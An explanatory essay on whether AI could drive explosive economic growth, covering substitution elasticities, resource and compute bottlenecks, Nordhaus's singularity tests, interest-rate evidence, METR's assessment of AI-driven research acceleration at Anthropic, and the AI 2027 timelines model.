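Even a feedback loop that researchers have measured well can stall when something it needs runs short. Economists tend to ask about such shortages first, because cheap and plentiful things rarely limit how fast an economy grows. William Baumol pointed out in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly expand. Jones gives the recent example of computers that invert matrices extremely quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

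A shortage might stop growth after output has doubled, or only after it has risen a thousandfold. When growth stops depends largely on how well plentiful inputs can replace the scarce one.

### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If an input's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, buyers use about σ percent less of it relative to the other. The constant-elasticity production function builds this number into a formula for output. With two equally weighted inputs, $X$ and $Z$, it is

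$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} Z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Suppose both inputs start at 1, and $X$ then rises to 1,000 while $Z$ stays at 1. If σ is 2, the inputs replace each other easily. The exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is 1/2, so output is (½ × 31.6 + ½ × 1)², or 266. If σ is 0.5, the inputs replace each other poorly. The exponent is −1, so output is 1/(½ × 0.001 + ½ × 1), or just under 2.

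The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of $X$ times the square root of $Z$.)

| Increase in one input | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 2.0 | 1.35 |
| 1 million times | 250,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.35 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling and gets close to it early. At 0.5, the first tenfold increase brings over four-fifths of all the gain there will ever be. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for the ceiling:

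$$\text{largest possible rise in output} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of total spending on tasks that become unlimited. Software is about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited software would raise output by only 2 percent if σ were 0.5, and by about 1 percent if σ were 0.3, the value they use. They also consider unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. That would raise output by 19 percent with σ at 0.3, but more than triple it with σ at 0.75.

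These examples assume that nobody changes jobs. If everyone who used to do cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and was just as productive there, the 19 percent gain would become about 78 percent. Moving resources also explains much of the hundredfold rise in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, in which AI supplies 90 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5. The ceiling formula alone gives a tenfold rise, and the other factor of ten comes from moving the economy's remaining resources into the last 10 percent of tasks.

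### When some essential tasks are left over

The ceiling holds for a fixed set of automated tasks. It rises as machines take over more tasks, and growth then depends on how fast they do so. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion and colleagues combine automation with Baumol's observation. In one case, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth settles at a steady rate even as the economy approaches complete automation. If σ is 0.5 and the fraction is 1 percent, output per person grows by about 2 percent a year, and still does after 300 years, when machines do 95 percent of all tasks.

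Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth from a similar production function by assuming that machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks each year, a different pace of automation. Machines therefore take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The table compares the two paces at σ = 0.5, assuming that automated tasks are never in short supply and that people move to the tasks that haven't been automated.

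| Year | Tasks left, if machines take 1% of the remainder | Growth | Tasks left, if machines take 1% of the original total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 2% |
| 50 | 61% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| 90 | 40% | 2% | 10% | 21% |
| 95 | 38% | 2% | 5% | 44% |
| 99 | 37% | 2% | 1% | 300% |

Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for essential tasks that limit total output. A model with weak links can predict either steady or explosive growth, depending on whether the last tasks are harder to automate than the earlier ones.

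Jones and Tonetti's estimates for US private business allow a rough check. Machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share of all tasks newly automated each year fell from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.4, but the share of remaining tasks automated each year stayed between 1.6 and 1.9 percent. Automating a roughly constant share of the remaining tasks gives steady growth, although these estimates describe technologies that could each do only a few kinds of work.

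### Jones and Tonetti's growth path

To get these shares, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in an industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in past years. They call this measurement "heroic". They infer from the shares and official statistics that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

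The model has a feedback loop. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output. A fixed share of output pays for research, which makes machines better, though ideas get harder to find at a rate based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. One version assumes machines keep improving as they have across private business. The other assumes all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

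| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| When income becomes infinite | after 2100, if machines can eventually do every task | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the private-business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. For about 75 years, the results look the same whether machines will eventually do everything or people will always be needed for 3 percent of tasks. The computer-industry simulation starts in 2020 with growth at twice the actual rate, so its result is better read as about forty years after such a change begins.

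The model's feedback strength is 0.95 in the private-business version, just below the threshold of 1, and 2.06 in the computer-industry version. Using 2.06 as the exponent in the simple growth equation gives a singularity after 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years to reach one because people still do some essential tasks for most of that time.

The prediction of slow acceleration looks more secure than the claim that the private-business version stays below the threshold. By the paper's approximate formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 at the same pace of automation would put the feedback at 1.3. Growth would then eventually explode, but probably not for a century or more.

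The 3.6-point gap is sensitive to its assumptions too. Its lower bound falls to 0.1 points if machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. The figures have also changed between drafts. The February abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the gap at at least 5 points a year, and the March version lowered this to 3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes a fastest scenario with 13 percent growth by 2040, compared with just under 10 percent in the March version. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because automation could come earlier than the model allows.

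Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 is the elasticity between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite higher estimates, from 0.45 to 0.87, but these are for the elasticity between capital and labour, so they don't show that 0.3 is too low. The capital-labour elasticity also reflects firms handing more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are.

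Dominic Coey raises other objections to the model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). The model has a single stock of ideas that improves productivity across all tasks, whereas companies have strong incentives to work on whichever tasks are holding up production. It doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular. Its parameters come from decades of data and may change as AI improves, which is Lucas's objection again. It also assumes that either a machine or a person does each task, although AI often helps a person do a task better.

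Coey's most important suggestion is to add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment instead of with the human population. The production function could already represent them as machines that are good at every task, but the calibration excludes them by having machines take over the remaining tasks in the same gradual order as before. The forecast is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens if AI resembles earlier automation, but poor evidence that it will. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building models that include them.

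### How much room the physical economy has

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop growth, and ask whether that would happen before growth reached 30 percent a year. People have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output needed land in proportion, it could rise 67-fold before the land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30 percent a year. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use, enough for about 26 years of such growth. Nobody would build on all habitable land or capture all sunlight, so the practical limits are lower. But the calculation also leaves out improvements in efficiency, such as taller buildings.

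Factories and machines might be a tighter limit because they take time to build. Explosive growth requires the capital stock to expand by around 30 percent a year. China's economy sustained growth of about 10 percent and reached 15 percent at its fastest. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that record is feasible if AI helps with construction, but this is a judgement rather than an estimate.

They also calculate a 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They base this estimate on a single case, the slowdown in population growth, which interrupted a much longer acceleration. They lower the estimate after looking at specific resources.

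Tasks that still need people could be a stronger constraint. Suppose AI systems are unreliable enough that people must still do or supervise a quarter of all tasks, and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1/3. Output could then rise at most eightfold, or about 11 percent a year if the rise took twenty years. Erdil and Besiroglu regard both assumptions as unfavourable to rapid growth, though they can't rule them out.

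Full automation might also take a long time. If output rises ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth averages 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition, which would mean average growth of 26 to 36 percent a year, with the fastest growth near the end. They judge each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They also warn against treating the obstacles as independent, because several depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If that elasticity is lower than expected, many obstacles become more serious at once.

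### Constraints on AI research itself

An intelligence explosion limited to software would need little land or machinery, but AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. If AI systems supplied unlimited research labour while the number of chips stayed fixed, experiments could become the bottleneck. (They also take time, which sets a minimum length for each round of improvement.)

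The ceiling formula shows how much depends on σ here. Parker Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent 700 million dollars on salaries and a billion on research compute in 2024, which makes labour's share about 41 percent. Unlimited labour would then raise research effort by these amounts, if the company had divided its spending sensibly:

| σ between labour and compute | Largest possible rise in research effort |
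|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| 0.7 | 3.4 times |
| 0.8 | 8.4 times |
| 0.9 | about 120 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A bottleneck therefore exists at every value below 1, but at 0.9 it would allow a very large burst of progress first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI making the same point and saying it knew of no good estimate of this parameter for AI research.

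Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for such a constraint in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, is above 1, a software explosion needs only returns to research above 1, as in any fully automated loop. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing without more compute, so software progress can explode only if each improvement makes the next percentage gain easier to find. They consider this implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

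One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies increased their compute per employee by a larger proportion than its relative price fell, σ must be above 1. The estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and labour substitute easily.

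Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, not just compute. It counts these experiments by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The estimate was −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

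The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold, while an experiment on the largest models comes to need 100 times as much compute. A company with the same staff and wages buys 50 times as much research compute as before. If we measure its purchases in compute, the price falls tenfold and the quantity rises 50-fold, which implies a σ of 1.7. If we count large experiments instead, the price of each rises tenfold and the number falls by half, which implies a σ of 0.3.

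We can't tell from the data which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so they acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is also weak, because adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if compute alone were the right measure.

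Better evidence might come from the research itself. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a key question for Henry Josephson is whether important improvements found on small models also work on large ones. If they do, AI researchers can test many ideas with little compute. If the benefits of the most important ones appear only at large scale, more researchers will mostly compete for the same chips.

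Data could also be a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress attributed to algorithms has come from better data. Filtering the text used in early training probably gives a one-time gain. AI systems might help produce the data for later training, such as practice tasks with automatic scoring, but companies publish almost nothing about what this costs.

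People may also have to keep doing some research tasks, such as judging which questions are worth pursuing. If these tasks were a small share of the work, they would not prevent a large speed-up, provided the other inputs kept pace. For example, if a tenth of the work still needed people and all the human researchers moved into it, research effort could still rise 27-fold at σ = 0.3 and 100-fold at σ = 0.5.

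### Acceleration that stays narrow or runs out

AI research might avoid all these shortages and accelerate without much effect elsewhere. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback loop includes only the narrow capability that improves algorithms. The loop can therefore pass its threshold regardless of what happens to the broad capability that raises output outside AI research.

Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.1. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, efficiency grows 1.26 times as fast. But broad capability may depend on data that better algorithms can't replace, such as records of how people handle unusual problems at work. If each percentage gain in efficiency now raises broad capability by only 63 percent as much as it used to, broad capability grows at 0.79 times its old rate. Algorithms would then improve faster while the skills most customers pay for improved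 more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues note that the split is a simplification and that narrow progress could spill over, for instance if AI researchers discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

Even within AI research, progress may come in "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient every year, total efficiency rises by 82 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. By then the unimproved process uses almost all the compute, and total efficiency can never exceed twice its starting level. The arithmetic is the same as in the production function with σ at 0.5.

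A spurt can also end because the improved part reaches its own limit. If a program runs a chip at half its maximum speed, better code can at most double the speed. During the first year, a researcher measuring the loop might find it above the threshold and predict lasting acceleration. To check for this, companies could report which parts of the training process AI is improving and each part's share of the total cost. Progress could resume if AI became able to improve the neglected process, and the reward for making it do so would be large.

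A constraint should count in an argument about takeoff only if someone states how large it is and how hard it would be to get round. It isn't enough to say that there will be bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that England tried to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. The bans had little effect, because people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left anyway.

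The same standard applies to a forecaster who says that AI will find a way around every shortage. With OpenAI's 2024 spending and a σ of 0.5, even unlimited AI researchers using the same chips would have to learn about six times as much from each unit of experimental compute to raise research effort tenfold. The forecaster should explain how the researchers would do that.

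## Comparing the model's other predictions with events

Nobody can check a predicted takeoff date until it arrives, but a mechanism that will cause takeoff should also affect things people already measure. The growth rate of world population, for example, departed from von Foerster's formula decades before the total did. For models of economic growth, the early signs include changes in wages, interest rates and the price of machines.

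### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, published in 2021), William Nordhaus, who had criticised Forrester's *World Dynamics*, worked out what the economy should look like on the way to a singularity. He starts with computing, which has become cheaper much faster than almost anything else. Whether this makes the whole economy accelerate depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, buyers spend a growing share of their money on the input that is getting cheaper, so the fastest-improving part of the economy makes up more and more of the total. If σ is below 1, its share shrinks, as in Baumol's account of farming and services.

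Suppose capital earns a third of all income, and effective capital per worker, which counts better computers as more capital, grows by 6 percent a year. Output per worker then grows by 2 percent a year at the start.

| Year | Capital's share, σ = 1.25 | Growth | Capital's share, σ = 0.8 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 2.0% | 33% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 48% | 2.9% | 19% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 62% | 3.7% | 10% | 0.6% |

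With σ at 1.25, capital's share of income and the growth rate rise together, so a statistician could see the share climbing long before growth exploded. (Growth rises faster in Nordhaus's own model, because a richer economy also builds capital faster.)

He looked for this and other signs, mostly in official US statistics:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Consumer spending | No |
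| Productivity growth speeds up | Total factor productivity | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Income accounts | Yes, slowly |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Capital stock and output | No |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | Investment prices | No |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Capital stock by type | Yes, slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | Wages | No |

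In Nordhaus's model, wages rise because capital never fully replaces workers, and each worker has more and more of it to work with. The wage test may therefore seem odd to people who expect machines to push wages down. Nordhaus projected the two favourable trends forward and found they would take about a century to reach the levels that go with a singularity.

Some of these signs have since become stronger. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US workers received 53.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since 1947. Labour productivity has also grown somewhat faster since 2023 than in the 2010s. But workers' share had been falling since about 2000, long before AI could have had much effect, and economists also blame offshoring and the market power of large firms.

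The price test shows why a sign is evidence only for or against a particular model. In May 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that computing power might be getting more expensive. In Nordhaus's model, that would be evidence against a singularity. Todd interprets it the opposite way, because better algorithms make each chip more useful, so buyers would bid up the price if chips were scarce.

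All these tests look for a gradual approach to a singularity. Noahpinion argues that a technology usually does little for productivity until it becomes worth adopting, and then raises it quickly. If AI follows that pattern, national statistics would show little effect until late. Nordhaus's results are therefore good evidence only against a singularity from the kind of computers that businesses have been buying since the 1950s.

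### Kurzweil's growth forecast

In the January 2001 version of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil wrote that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year, which policymakers then treated as the maximum. He also expected recessions to become shallow and short. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares these forecasts with the record. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the Great Depression came about seven years after the essay. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints.

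In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Ray Kurzweil argues that much of the missing growth exists but that GDP doesn't count it. A smartphone is far more powerful than the computer his university bought for 3.1 million dollars in 1963, but it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP, and many online services are free. He cites a calculation that the time Americans spend on social media implies a benefit of over a trillion dollars a year.

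The statistics do miss these benefits, but the gap is too small to explain the forecast's error. If growth had held at 3.5 percent from 2002 to 2024, the US economy would have ended up about a third larger than it did, whereas a trillion dollars was roughly 5 percent of US output around 2020. The explanation also removes one reason to care about the forecast, because governments can't pay for pensions by taxing benefits that never appear in anyone's income.

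To work out what growth would be surprising enough to count as evidence, FAI also fitted a simple textbook model to quarterly US growth since late 2020 and projected it to the end of 2027. Quarterly growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would be outside the model's 99 percent range, but 5 percent would not. Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, which FAI quotes in January 2026, is therefore easy to test, but an OpenAI employee's forecast of more than 5 percent in 2027 could come true for ordinary reasons.

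### Interest rates

People who expected to be far richer in twenty years would want to borrow and spend now, and few would want to save. Interest rates would have to rise until enough of them were willing to lend. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. The argument rests on a relation that Hanson also used in his model of investment:

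$$\text{real interest rate} = \rho + \theta g$$

Here $\rho$ is impatience, $g$ is expected growth in consumption, and $\theta$ is how quickly extra income loses its value. If $\rho$ is 1 percent and $\theta$ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they would have less reason to save. So low rates are evidence that investors expect neither outcome soon.

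Real rates have tended to be higher when and where forecasters expected faster growth. Because long-term rates were low when the three economists wrote, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds has since risen, from slightly below zero at the end of 2021 to around 2.5 percent in late 2025, still below the roughly 4 percent of 2000. Government deficits and central bank policy alone could explain the rise.

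The main objection is that investors may be wrong. Few have thought hard about explosive growth, and those who expect it can't easily correct bond prices. They could bet against long-term bonds, but they might lose money for years first, and by the time they won they would have little use for the money because they would be either rich already or dead.

Even a well-informed market would respond only weakly to a modest probability. A bond that pays a fixed sum in 30 years is worth almost nothing to someone who will by then be enormously rich, but it keeps its full value if growth stays normal. A 10 percent chance of an explosion therefore takes about 10 percent off the bond's price, and over 30 years that adds only a third of a percentage point to its yearly return. These figures use the same equation and assume that any explosion starts in year ten, with growth of 30 percent a year:

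| Probability of explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.4% |

A real interest rate of 2.5 percent is strong evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely in the next decade or two. It doesn't show whether they put the chance at 10 percent or ignore the possibility, because other influences move interest rates by more than that difference would.

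### Spending on programmers

Programming is the job where AI has made the clearest difference, so large productivity gains should show up there first. In November 2026 Hanson pointed out on Overcoming Bias that total spending on programmers (their number times their wages) had not noticeably risen. He says economists would clearly predict a rise if AI had made programmers much more productive overall.

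That prediction also assumes that total spending on software rises when software gets cheaper, and that the extra money goes to programmers rather than to the companies that sell them AI. If AI halves the price of a piece of software and demand has a price elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 41 percent more and spend 29 percent less. Flat spending could therefore mean small productivity gains, or large gains with an elasticity near 1. Adding firms' spending on coding AI to the total would improve the test.

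Hanson's readers objected that his test came too early. One wrote that many engineers had recognised the potential of coding agents only about a year before, and that few companies had been through an annual review or hiring plan since adopting them. Another described an engineer who uses AI to make a code library three times faster, but whose colleagues reject the change because they can't easily verify it. These delays are plausible at ordinary companies but less so at AI companies, which adopt their own tools first. Hanson's test doesn't look at AI companies separately.

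He thinks that even an explosion in mathematical and coding ability would take decades to spread through the economy, because it would not make AI much faster at learning other jobs.

### Crossing the threshold unseen

Progress in AI itself is a more direct test, but a graph of it can mislead in both directions. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

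$$R = \frac{\chi a}{H}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of further research, and $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system. $H$, which Burtsev writes as σ, is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. When $R$ is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. Apart from the delay between cycles, $R > 1$ is the same condition as a growth exponent above 1.

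Acceleration increases from zero as $R$ rises above 1. In Burtsev's reference case, which has no feedback, AI reaches human level after 24 years. Suppose $R$ rises to 1.2 at the start of that path and a gain takes six months to affect research. A small lead over the reference case would then take about 44 years to double. If research ran ten times as fast, doubling would take about six years. No benchmark could detect the first case, and noise might hide the second for years. Because of the six-month delay, the lead can't double in less than about 1.9 years at this value of $R$, however fast research goes.

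Progress can be fast without self-amplification because money, chips and researchers raise the speed of research without changing $R$. Weak feedback can also add up. In Burtsev's simulations, AI first reaches an assumed human level and then an assumed superhuman one, and improvement gets harder as AI approaches a ceiling:

| Simulation | Highest R | Years to human level | Further years to superhuman level |
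|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak feedback | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Stronger feedback | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Very strong feedback | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The weak loop never gets near the threshold, but it brings the superhuman level forward by 22 years. The third loop is above the threshold only briefly, well before AI reaches human level. Burtsev chose the loops' strengths to produce different outcomes and says that no data yet determine them, so the years are not forecasts. His argument about graphs doesn't depend on them. To find out whether a loop is above its threshold, researchers need to measure the feedback and the rising difficulty over several cycles.

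### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at such a loop. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and algorithmic progress, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

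The main evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for every choice the researchers made. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models.

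Training compute was already growing, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

The 80 percent figure for AI's share of the acceleration is a guess, as METR acknowledges. It is based partly on ruling out training compute as the cause and partly on interviews and staff surveys, which METR found consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

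The surveys are the weakest part. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these quick Slack polls as very weak evidence. One possible reason comes from a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, twelve times the labour would make software improve 3.9 times as fast. If software had accounted for half of earlier progress, total progress would be about 2.5 times as fast, which is still above METR's central estimate. Either the employees overestimated their gains, or something outside their control limited the results.

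Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's 1.9. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which again was not a finding of a sustained doubling. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

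Part of the disagreement is about what "twice as fast" means. METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of today's pace to the past pace. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would now run at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI would be making research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That result is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that the August report understated the acceleration.

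Forecasts of slow change did badly here too. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, and in May it had publicly criticised an Anthropic risk report for not supporting its own conclusion. That is a reason to trust METR's honesty, but its researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

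### The public trend and rival explanations

The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a different pattern for the industry as a whole. Its top score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026, the score has risen about 14 points a year since then, with no second jump. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

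The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI accounted for most of the acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, then sped up by about the same factor as OpenAI's. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited a year later than OpenAI from large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains reasoning models by rewarding successful answers. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents available in 2024 were not good enough.

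This is the most serious alternative to METR's reading, since it accepts the acceleration and explains its size with something that had already happened elsewhere. It explains the newest evidence from OpenAI less well. OpenAI published scores for how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase, measured before any reasoning training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Reasoning training can't directly explain this, but larger models could, as could training data that happened to resemble the test.

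Another possible cause is compute for experiments, as distinct from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it by 46 percent. AI's share of the acceleration would then be under half. The extra compute should be credited to AI when testing a forecast of a feedback loop that runs through investment, but not when testing a forecast of a software explosion on a fixed supply of chips.

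A single model can also distort a short trend. Todd and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, which stood out in the spring of 2026, might have been ahead because it was trained with an unusually large amount of compute. METR later gained access to the compute figures, which make this an unlikely explanation for the whole year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models more to its internal benchmarks than to independent ones.

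Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A fair test of whether AI is speeding up its own development would need to exclude all of these:

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it would be |
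|---|---|
| Training compute grew faster | Records showing steady growth, which METR says it saw |
| Research compute grew faster | Yearly figures for compute used in experiments |
| Anthropic hired researchers faster | Faster progress after allowing for staff numbers |
| Reasoning training reached Anthropic late | A further acceleration after the first |
| Scores rose mainly on easily checked or familiar tasks | The same acceleration on independent tests of messier work |
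| The earlier period was unusually slow | The same result with a longer baseline |

Independent tests are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

If the late arrival of reasoning training explains Anthropic's faster pace, its scores should change pace once and then follow a straight line, as OpenAI's scores on the public index did after 2024. If a strong feedback loop explains it, Anthropic's pace should keep rising even if its staff and compute grow no faster than before. Another year of scores, published with the compute figures, could distinguish these explanations. A straight line would still not rule out a feedback loop just above its threshold, because such a loop would barely bend the graph at first.

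## A worked appraisal of the AI 2027 timelines model and its successor

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. The story spread much more widely than the timelines model behind its dates. Lifland explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the decisive step had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes 2027 as the group's single most likely year. So the model has to show that 2027 was a serious possibility, not that AI would probably get there by then.

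### The April 2025 forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder". With 5 percent of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers. Each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizon until AI can handle tasks long enough for the job. These are its main inputs, in working time (a year is 2,000 hours):

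| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 80% success, early 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judgement |
| First doubling of the horizon | 4.5 months | Judgement between several measured trends |
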